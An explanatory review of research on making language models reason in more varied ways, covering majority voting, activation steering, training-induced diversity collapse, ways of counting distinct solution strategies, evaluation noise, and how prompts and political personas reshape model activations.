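# Producing diverse reasoning in language models: prompts, activation steering and training objectives

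## How a language model produces a line of reasoning, and what can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance. Two runs on the same mathematics problem therefore rarely match word for word, but they often share an approach, meaning the underlying method by which a solution reaches its answer. Consider the problem of finding the shortest distance from the origin to the line 3x + 4y = 25. An algebraic solution writes y in terms of x, substitutes it into x² + y² and completes the square to find that the expression is smallest at x = 3, y = 4, where the distance is 5. A geometric solution uses the right triangle that the line forms with the two axes. Its legs are 25/3 and 25/4, its area is 625/24 and its hypotenuse is 125/12, so its height above the hypotenuse, which is the required distance, is 5. A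 model that answers this problem eight times may well use the algebraic approach every time, varying only the layout or details such as which variable it eliminates.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. Of the six correct solutions they show, four put the sides into the same textbook formula, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. Two of the four formula solutions make the same mistake, placing the right angle at the wrong corner, which doesn't affect the answer.

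Larger models have a milder form of the same habit. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 80 competition problems to four leading models of early 2026, which solved 95 to 100 per cent of them. When asked for several distinct strategies, each model produced between 110 and 184 valid ones in total, while human solvers had posted 217 online. The comparison favours the humans because it sets one response from one model against the pooled work of many people. Most research on the subject uses much smaller open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and tests them on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Its findings may not carry over to the largest models or to other kinds of task.

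### Why several attempts need to differ

People who use language models on hard problems often generate several attempts and keep one answer. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, they keep the most common final answer. In best-of-N selection, a scoring program (usually another trained model) rates N solutions, and they keep the one with the highest score. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A perfect method of choosing among the k attempts would get this score.

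Suppose three attempts in ten reach the right answer. If the seven wrong attempts give seven different answers, the right answer wins the vote, so voting can help even a model that is usually wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If four of the seven make the same mistake, the right answer loses by four to three, and running the model a thousand more times at those rates makes the loss more certain. Best-of-N has a similar weakness. When every attempt contains the same error, the scorer has nothing better to pick, as *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) observes.

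Under a standard formula, if the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then N attempts are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) calculates that eight attempts at a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand attempts at a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates.

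Shared errors can make voting less accurate than a single attempt on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 attempts from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy, compared with a single attempt, on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen, because a few questions improved a great deal. Both models were weak on this test, where guessing earns about 25 per cent, so their most common answer was often wrong.

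The problem persists with more capable reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, each with and without a long written chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model used reasoning, typically by 13 percentage points. The models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37 to 14 per cent. These two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall benefit from voting changed little.

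None of this yet shows that different approaches are the cure, since attempts can also differ by making unrelated arithmetic slips. Lee and colleagues tested the point directly. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, write several solution plans for each problem, had a weaker model follow each plan many times, and then assembled sets of equal size that covered one, two or four plans. On average a single solution was equally good in every set, so any gain had to come from the mixture. With 16 solutions per set, the percentage of problems solved rose as follows when the set covered four approaches instead of one:

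| Model | Majority voting | Best-of-16 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |

These gains were measured under favorable conditions. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three workable approaches, about a third of their original collection. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, its gain from voting fell from 6.4 points to 2.4.

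Nitarach's own experiments, however, found no clear benefit from mixing prompts. On 50 olympiad-level problems, eight attempts with one prompt averaged 39.3 correct answers, while an even mix of four prompts, each recommending a different strategy, scored 38. Two milder mixes scored 40. Repeated runs of the single prompt varied with a standard deviation of 1.7, so these differences are too small to mean much. Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts, found it negative in all 19 cases, and concluded that there was no shared error left for mixing to remove. The estimate doesn't support that conclusion. Its formula compares attempts within a single problem, and a little algebra shows that for N attempts it returns −1/(N − 1) for every possible split of right and wrong answers, which is −0.143 for eight attempts. It also leaves out problems that every attempt got wrong, where a shared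 error would do most harm. Nitarach also suggests, more plausibly, that the alternative prompts were mostly weaker on their own, so the accuracy lost by including them can cancel the benefit of variety.

### From one token to the next

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the input is the distance problem followed by "Solution:", the model looks up the final colon in a table and retrieves a list of numbers called its embedding. In Gaperon, the open model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), this list has 4,096 entries and then passes through 32 layers.

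Each layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the colon's vector, which at first encodes little more than "colon", comes to reflect the equation of the line and the request for a distance. Its feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update is a sum:

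vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at each position is the residual stream. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main channel between the parts of the model. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there. It converts the final vector at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

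A sampling rule then picks a token. Its most familiar setting is the temperature, T, which divides all the scores before they become probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so lowering T makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose only two tokens can follow "Solution:", "Substitute" with a score of 2 and "Draw" with a score of 0.

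| Temperature | "Substitute" | "Draw" | Chance that all eight runs begin with "Substitute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 86% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 36% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 8% |

The model appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the process. If a solution opens with "Draw", every later prediction depends on that word. The written steps before a final answer are called a chain of thought. Because they feed back into the model's input, they are part of the computation as well as a record of it. In Bahuguna's samples from Qwen2.5-7B, a chain ran to about 600 tokens, each chosen by a random draw. Very few of those draws can plausibly decide between algebra and geometry. Most determine wording or the next digit of a calculation, and a higher temperature makes those draws more random too.

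### Four places to intervene

The prompt is the earliest place to intervene. Adding "use geometry" puts new tokens in the input, and attention can carry their influence to every later position. The weights, the parameters fixed by training, do not change. A prompt can name an approach, but somebody has to think of the approach first or ask the model to list some.

The sampling rule is at the other end of the path. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's scores for the current step, only how the next token is drawn from them. It affects later activations only through the token drawn. Ordinary sampling also treats each run separately, so the eighth run is not influenced by the previous seven having used algebra. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) make this lack of coordination their main criticism of such methods in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation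 Steering*.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour while it is generating by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to an activation. One way to obtain the vector is to compare activations from contrasting examples. Khanh and colleagues add their vectors to a hidden state of the model, while Zhu and colleagues add theirs to the outputs of the separate attention units inside a layer. In both methods, a vector that is too large can wipe out the information already there and make the model produce nonsense.

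Before steering, researchers usually want to know what an activation contains, and three tools recur in this work:

- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which does not prove that the model uses it.
- A sparse autoencoder feature is one of many directions into which a separately trained dictionary breaks up an activation. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has numbers, with only a few active at once, and many of them have a readable meaning. The reconstruction is imperfect, so some of the original activation gets lost.
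- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a difference in the output. In a well-known example that Zhang and colleagues recount, researchers scrambled the words "Space Needle" in a prompt, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time to find which ones brought "Seattle" back.

The model's weights can also be changed, but only through training. The dominant training method for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples solutions, an automatic check marks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. If two of eight solutions are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the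 rest receive 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. The usual version also divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards. The calculation doesn't take the approach into account, so eight correct algebraic solutions receive the same rewards as four algebraic and four geometric ones that are all correct. In practice, this kind of training tends to concentrate a model's samples on few solutions, an effect known as diversity collapse.

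For an intervention at any of these places, we need to know both whether it changes the model's activations in a way that matters and whether it changes the model's approach to the problem. Even a trivial rewording of the prompt changes some activations, so a measured difference means little until an experiment shows that it affects the output. Khanh and colleagues, whose method pushes the activations of parallel runs apart, concede that activations and reasoning paths do not correspond one to one. For example, eight runs could have widely different activations and still all solve a problem by completing the square.

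## Deciding when two solutions differ, and counting them

The algebraic and geometric ways of finding the distance from the origin to the line 3x + 4y = 25 are clearly different approaches, but other cases are harder to classify. For example, a solver could draw a circle of radius r around the origin and find the r at which it just touches the line, which also leads to a quadratic equation in x. Any count of approaches depends on how the counter classifies such cases. The work therefore starts with a definition of when two approaches differ and a check that people can apply it, before moving on to software.

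### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues compare only correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects, which the distance problem can illustrate:

- **Mathematical tools** are the techniques a solution uses. Completing the square is algebra, while the area of the triangle is geometry.
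- **Structural definitions** are the way a solution sets the problem up. The circle solution introduces an unknown radius and asks when a quadratic has exactly one root. The algebraic solution minimises x² + y² directly.
- **Representational viewpoint** is the way a solution interprets the objects in the problem. A vector solution reads the equation as the dot product of (3, 4) and (x, y). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so 25 is at most 5 times the distance, and the distance is at least 5.

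Differences in wording, notation, layout or exposition are surface-level and don't count.

This definition depends on what counts as "meaningfully" different, and other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. Yang and colleagues group solutions by the decisive move that gives each one its structure, and they define the groups afresh for each problem. One of their problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. Solutions in one group use the fact that the leftover cube can always go on top, so every tower of eight matches exactly one ordering of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260 towers. Solutions in another group split the towers by the colour of the leftover cube and add 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 instead started from all 6,561 ways to colour eight positions and subtracted the forbidden ones. The coders put this solution in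 the group that splits by colour, but someone applying the definition of Lee and colleagues could reasonably say it uses a different tool.

Some definitions are much finer. The judge prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats two solutions as different if they differ in crucial intermediate steps, even when they share a general approach. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also separates solutions by the techniques used at key steps. It ignores the final answer, so it groups a solution containing an arithmetic slip with a correct one that uses the same techniques. The same eight solutions could form two groups under one definition and five under another, so it is unsafe to compare counts between papers.

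To test whether people can apply their definition, Lee and colleagues assembled 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. For each problem they chose two pairs they considered the same and two they considered different. Two annotators labelled each pair independently, drawn from a group of seventeen who all had at least a bachelor's degree in a field related to engineering. The two agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The definition is therefore usable, but people applying it often disagree in some areas of mathematics. Agreement was 91 per cent in algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability.

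### What the common measures pick up

Most studies don't use people or a definition of this kind. They use a formula that turns a set of solutions into a number, and five are common:

- **N-gram distance** compares short runs of words, usually pairs. It is the share of distinct word pairs that the two texts do not have in common. "The distance is 5" and "the distance equals 5" contain five distinct word pairs between them and share one, so their distance is 0.8, although only one word changed.
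- **Self-BLEU** scores each solution's overlap with all the others, using a formula from machine translation. Researchers subtract the average from 1 to get a measure of diversity.
- **Embedding distance** uses a separate model to turn each solution into a vector that represents its meaning. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors.
- **Distinct equations** is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. Writing y = mx + b in one solution and mx − y + b = 0 in another adds a "different" equation.
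- **Step-level divergence** comes from Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*. A language model summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model turns each step into a vector. The formula matches every step of the shorter summary to its nearest step in the longer one and averages the distances. A wordier retelling of the same solution should score low, because each step finds a close match.

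Lee and colleagues compared word-pair distance and embedding distance with their human labels and found errors in both directions. In one case, two solutions tested the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used a different method with notation similar to one of them. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the two with similar notation.

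Lee and colleagues trace such errors to two features of mathematical writing. One is shared scaffolding, the restated conditions, routine setup and formatted answer that nearly every correct solution contains. On the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61 per cent of all correct solutions. On problems with more overlap than this, both measures were much worse at separating matching pairs from different ones. The other feature is paraphrase. They rewrote solutions without changing the approach, at first making only local changes to wording or notation. Even these light rewrites pushed matching pairs further apart than different pairs.

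Summarising solutions before comparing them should remove much of this noise, and Ju and colleagues present evidence that it does. For each of 100 problems with long solutions, they used each measure to select the two solutions it rated furthest apart, then asked a language model whether the two used different strategies. The model judged the strategies different for 53 per cent of the pairs chosen by step-level divergence, 48 per cent for embeddings of the summaries, 40 per cent for embeddings of the full text and 27 per cent for random pairs. With only 100 problems, the five-point difference between step-level divergence and embedded summaries could easily be chance, so most of the improvement may come from summarising.

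The language model that gave these verdicts probably also judged solutions to be different too often. When judging whole sets of solutions, it found more than one strategy in only 42 per cent of the problems from which the 100 came. For the pairs, it was instructed to look for differences within a shared high-level strategy, which may explain why the figure rose to 53 per cent.

### Telling two approaches from three

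A measure that can distinguish one approach from several may still be useless for detecting when a model has gained one more. Lee and colleagues tested this by drawing two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, one covering more approaches than the other, and checking which set each measure rated as more diverse. Tier 1 compares one approach with two, Tier 2 compares two with three, and Tier 3 compares three with four. They repeated the draw 500 times per problem. Random guessing would be right half the time.

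All five measures did well in Tier 1 but much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The pattern held for solutions from three models, for sets of six, for four other embedding models and for harder olympiad problems.

Part of the drop comes from the design. Four solutions form six pairs. Moving from one approach to two raises the number of pairs with different approaches from zero to four, but moving to three raises it only to five, and moving to four only to six. Any noisy measure that averages over pairs would therefore do worse in the higher tiers. The drop still matters, because a researcher whose model already has some variety needs to tell two approaches from three. But comparing individual pairs tests the formulas themselves more cleanly. In that comparison, embedding distance did worst for all three models, and step-level divergence, though more complex, did no better than counting shared word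 pairs.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Ju and colleagues. Solution length may explain some of the difference. Their solutions averaged up to 14,000 tokens, and nearly all the full-text embedding distances fell between 0 and 0.04, which made pairs hard to tell apart.

A newer measure, introduced in *PLDiv* (2026), uses the shape that solutions form when their steps are plotted as points. Solutions to one problem start from the same statement and end at the same answer, so two different routes form a loop. *PLDiv* reports that measuring these loops tracks a gradual loss of variety among solutions better than measuring their overall spread does. Tracking such a loss is easier than deciding whether a set contains two approaches or three.

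### A language model as judge

Alternatively, a language model can read the solutions and sort them. Lee and colleagues have GPT-5.2 group up to eight correct solutions to a problem by approach. For larger collections, they process several batches, take one solution from each resulting group and ask the model to group these representatives. This final pass can join groups that were split by mistake, but it can't separate solutions that an earlier pass wrongly put together.

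In early trials the judge separated solutions too readily, often because of differences in notation, formatting or an extra verification step. The final instructions tell it to group two solutions together whenever the distinction is ambiguous. If one sentence could explain why both work, they should usually share a group. Lee and colleagues wrote these instructions using a separate collection of solutions, so the 80 labelled pairs remained a fair test.

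The judge agreed with the human labels on 85 per cent of those 80 pairs, though the sample is small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from the high seventies to the low nineties. It matched the two annotators on 62 of the 64 pairs where they had agreed with each other. Since 85 per cent of 80 is 68, it must have matched the final label on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than chance. The judge is reliable when people find the question easy, but harder pairs may have no definite right answer.

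Other judges have similarly limited accuracy. The judge Ju and colleagues used agreed with people on 78 of 100 pairs. Its more common mistake was calling matching solutions different, which inflates measured diversity. Yang and colleagues had two models sort 924 solutions into groups, and people settled the 184 cases in which the models disagreed on some part of the coding. In a sample of solutions for which both models had chosen the same group, human reviewers chose a different one about 15 per cent of the time.

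Judges also need suitable problems, because a model can't show variety on a problem that has only one sensible solution. Lee and colleagues therefore filter their problems in four steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts each problem 16 times. Problems that it solves in fewer than a fifth of its attempts are dropped as too hard, and those with very short solutions as too simple.
2. GPT-5.2 proposes four approaches.
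3. Qwen3-4B tries each approach eight times, and an approach survives if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer.
4. GPT-5.2 checks that the surviving approaches really differ, and the problem stays if at least three do.

The share of problems that passed depends heavily on difficulty. Only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems passed, compared with 33 per cent of the problems in MATH, a large collection of competition problems, and 49 per cent of olympiad problems. Low diversity on easy tests may therefore be due more to the problems than to the model. Lee and colleagues reserved 469 of the passing MATH problems for their evaluations.

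### From groups to a number

The number of groups grows with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of solutions for each model or method. When Yang and colleagues ran four leading models on 20 problems, the first run produced 144 distinct strategies. A second run brought the total to 167, and a third to 177.

Coverage does this. Written cov@N, it is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions sampled from a model. If a model uses an approach with probability p, the chance that N independent solutions all miss it is (1 − p)^N. Adding up the chances of seeing each approach at least once gives

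cov@N = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Suppose a model solves a problem using one of three approaches, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Four independent solutions include the first approach at least once with probability 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992, the second with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590 and the third with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The sum of these probabilities is cov@4, the expected number of distinct approaches among the four solutions, and is about 1.93. If the model used all three approaches equally often, cov@4 would be about 2.41.

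| Shares of the three approaches | cov@4 | cov@16 | Shannon index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.93 | 2.79 | 0.80 |
| one third each | 2.41 | 3.00 | 1.10 |

The model in each row can use three approaches, but four solutions sampled from the first will almost always use the same one. The number of approaches seen also depends on N. With 16 solutions, the uneven model in the middle row produces almost as many as the even one.

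The last column shows an alternative, the Shannon index (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses. The index depends only on the shares, so it doesn't require choosing N. Coverage is easier to interpret because it is a number of approaches.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so Lee and colleagues estimate coverage from a larger sample. Of the six angle-bisector solutions described earlier, four used the textbook formula and the other two each used its own approach. There are 15 ways to draw two of the six. The formula appears in 14 of them and each of the other approaches appears in 5, so the estimate of cov@2 is (14 + 5 + 5)/15 = 1.6. Lee and colleagues draw 64 solutions per problem, discard the wrong ones and estimate cov@16 in the same way. This requires at least 16 correct solutions, so the score leaves out problems that the model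 rarely solves, where a new approach might be most useful.

Measured coverage also depends on the judge. For the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, cov@16 was 2.30 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 2.13 with Claude Sonnet 5, although the two judges match the human labels equally often. Under both judges, all four trained versions that Lee and colleagues compared had lower coverage than the untrained model. But the trained version with the highest coverage under GPT-5.2 had the lowest under Claude. A drop of half an approach is probably real, but a difference of a tenth of an approach between two training methods may depend on the judge.

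Some studies have the judge rate variety instead. In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), GPT-5.4 reads 32 solutions at once, scores their variety from 0 to 10 in three respects and averages the scores. One of the three includes the order of steps, which can change while the approach stays the same. A rating of 6 also can't be converted into a number of approaches.

Yang and colleagues compare models' strategies with a fixed list of human ones, which shows which strategies the models miss as well as how many. Gemini's 184 strategies included 150 of the 217 on the human list (69 per cent). All four models together found 175 of the 217, plus 50 valid strategies that no human solver had posted, so the human list is useful as a reference but incomplete.

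### Spread of activations

Measuring diversity from the model's activations would avoid relying on wording or judges. If eight parallel runs have activations that point in very different directions, they might be reasoning differently. Khanh and colleagues measure diversity by the volume that the runs' activation vectors span, and their steering method tries to increase that volume.

Runs with very different activations can still share an approach, partly because an activation in the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. After 600 tokens, one run may be about to write a digit and another the word "therefore". Two runs with different approaches may also be about to write the same word. Volume depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, so doubling the length of two vectors quadruples the area they span.

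The method's own results show that activation spread can be only loosely linked to the number of different solutions. On 500 problems at a temperature of 1, a judge counted an average of 3.14 different solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B, both with ordinary sampling and with the gentler of two steering settings designed to spread the activations. Activation spread takes little compute to measure and may be reasonable to manipulate, but a researcher still has to read or judge the solutions to learn whether the approaches changed.

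### How large a difference has to be

Many papers in this field report accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. Each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Khanh and colleagues ran their experiments with a single random seed (the number that fixes the model's random draws), and an improvement from 20.0 to 26.7 per cent on this test means that the model solved two more problems.

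The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the researchers ran the model on a new set of similar problems. If the model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 20 per cent on 30 problems it is √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or about 7 points, so the usual 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 6 to 34 per cent. At 84 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error is 1.6 points.

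Even these intervals can be too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard method is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case from the same experiments by Khanh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved none of the 30 problems at one temperature, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain.

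Judged diversity can be just as unstable. Khanh and colleagues used ordinary sampling on AIME24 at five temperatures, rising from 0.2 to 1, and their judge counted an average of 3.0, 6.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 6.7 different solutions. These swings are hard to explain by anything in the model. On MATH500 the count rose smoothly from 2.6 to 3.1.

Running the model with more seeds removes some of the noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on three mathematics tests with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. Averaging a few runs may not be enough. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) states that two five-run averages on AIME 2025 can differ by 5 to 10 points. The average varies less with more attempts per problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations on AIME24 of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points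 for averages of 16, 32 and 64 attempts.

Those 0.7 points describe repeated runs on the same 30 problems, and a different 30 might be easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of noise. With K attempts at each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(variance in difficulty between questions + average variance between attempts / K) / n

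Making more attempts per question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four attempts per question halve the total variance, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Pairing the results, by comparing two methods problem by problem, removes much of the remaining uncertainty. A hard set of problems lowers both methods' scores, so the difference between them varies much less than either score does. Suppose one method solves 420 of 500 problems and another solves 430. If the two results are treated as independent, the two-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 points. But if the methods disagree on only 30 problems, of which the better one solves 20 and the other 10, the standard error computed from the problem-by-problem differences is 1.1 points. The difference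 is then about 1.8 standard errors instead of 0.9, which is still short of the usual threshold of two.

Pairing and averaging over many attempts work best together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a coding test with 164 questions. With one attempt per question and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points before the result is statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

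When trained models are compared, chance differences between training runs also affect the result. Lee and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model three times with each of several methods, changing only the seed, and the standard deviation of cov@16 between runs was 0.09 to 0.14. If two methods are trained once each and differ by a tenth of an approach, that gap is therefore no larger than one would expect between two runs of the same method.

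## What a change of prompt does inside the model

Adding "use geometry" to the distance problem changes the model's activations, but even adding a comma would change them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The theorem applies to standard language models with randomly initialized weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

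The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a line on a page has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and one is easy to construct. For example, one attention unit can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of making the two activations coincide. Training doesn't make them coincide either, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't reduce its volume to zero.

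Real models behave as the theorem predicts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no two with the same last-token activation in any model or layer they tested. They counted two activations as the same if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in about 28 seconds per prompt.

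Activations preserve the whole prompt, so a difference in activations between two prompts isn't evidence that the model took a different approach. Some differences don't even show in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In some layers, the activations on the sentence's tokens moved towards a vector for aquariums. Telling the model not to think about the word produced a smaller shift in the same direction. Similarly, a model told to avoid algebra might write a purely geometric solution while its activations still contain traces of algebra.

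### How to find the differences that matter

To learn what the prompt "use geometry" does inside the model as it starts on the distance problem, a researcher needs comparable token positions, control prompts, a measure chosen in advance and an experiment that changes the activations directly.

The colon in "Solution:" is a good position for comparing runs, because every run contains it and the model predicts the first word of its solution there. Later positions are harder to match. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that the second step of one solution may set up the problem while the second step of another already contains the main calculation. Comparing the two by step number would mistake a difference in progress for a difference in approach.

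Two control prompts help isolate the effect of the instruction. A paraphrase such as "solve this geometrically" should change the activations in much the same way as "use geometry". A neutral instruction of similar length, such as "write neatly", shows how much the activations change when any instruction is added. The change of interest is the part that both geometric prompts produce and the neutral prompt does not.

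The researcher has to choose the measure first because an activation contains thousands of numbers, and some pattern among them will separate almost any two small sets of runs. In this case, the researcher could train a probe on other problems to tell runs that lead to geometric solutions from runs that lead to algebraic ones. The training prompts should name neither approach, because otherwise the probe might only detect the word "geometry".

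A researcher can test whether the model uses what the probe detects by copying the colon's activation from a run with "use geometry" into a run without it and counting how many more solutions are geometric. An increase would show that this activation carries part of the instruction's effect. No increase would be harder to interpret, because the instruction may act through other positions. Copying in the opposite direction has a similar weakness, because the words "use geometry" remain in the prompt and every later token can still attend to them.

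*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) used much of this procedure on simpler tasks. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was given the same 1,920 short stories under two prompts, one asking for the topic and the other for the emotion. Activations were recorded at the last token of the input, where the answer begins. Across six models, three of which also handle images, the difference in activations between prompts was tiny in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth, typically by more than a hundredfold.

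Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a single rule that converts the activations under one prompt into those under the other for any story. They fitted increasingly flexible rules on some stories and tested them on the rest. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every activation. The next also rotates the cloud of activations and scales it evenly. These two rules explained much of the change, but neither can alter the cloud's shape, so neither can bring stories with the same emotion closer together relative to the others.

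A general linear map, which can mix the dimensions of the activation, was the first rule to come close to reproducing the new arrangement. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced one layer's activation with each rule's prediction. Even the simple rules made the output more like the output under the other prompt, and the general linear map brought it closer still. A modest share of the total change can therefore have a large effect on the output, which measuring only the size of the change would miss.

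### Political personas

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) put the persona in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. One prompt read "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and another "Respond as an American conservative Republican". The controls were an empty system prompt and one asking for "a helpful AI assistant".

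The researchers put 9,493 common words into short questions, such as what comes to mind on hearing the word. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged it over five versions of the question. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. To make the good–bad axis, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the negative word's activation from the positive word's in each pair, and averaged the differences. A word's position between good and bad is the cosine between its activation and this axis. They recomputed the word activations and the axes under each system prompt.

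In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = .02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (r = .75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (r = .79). The helpful-assistant prompt, which has no political content, also raised the correlation between "liberal" and "good", to .21. Without this neutral control, that kind of shift would look like an effect of the persona.

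Other axes moved too, though less. Under the liberal persona, "collective" aligned with "strong" (cosine .35) and "successful" (.38), but under the conservative persona both cosines were close to zero. "Hard" aligned with "strong" under both personas, but more closely under the conservative one (.55) than the liberal one (.26).

Kozlowski and colleagues found the same pattern across eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. These differences correlated at .84 on average between models, and at .64 with differences between two much simpler word models, one trained only on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other only on conservative ones. The personas therefore reproduce real differences in how the two groups use words. The effect was weak in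 early layers and appeared about halfway through the model.

To test whether the new arrangement affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model along one axis while it made a judgement on another. For example, they asked whether the model associated a word more with "good" or "bad" while pushing its activation towards "hard" by a third of the activation's length. If a persona aligns "hard" with "good", the push should make the answer "good" more likely. They tested all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes, averaging each effect over 1,000 words.

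| Persona being steered | Its own alignments | Helpful assistant's alignments | Opposite persona's alignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | .59 | .54 | .44 |
| Conservative | .74 | .64 | .57 |

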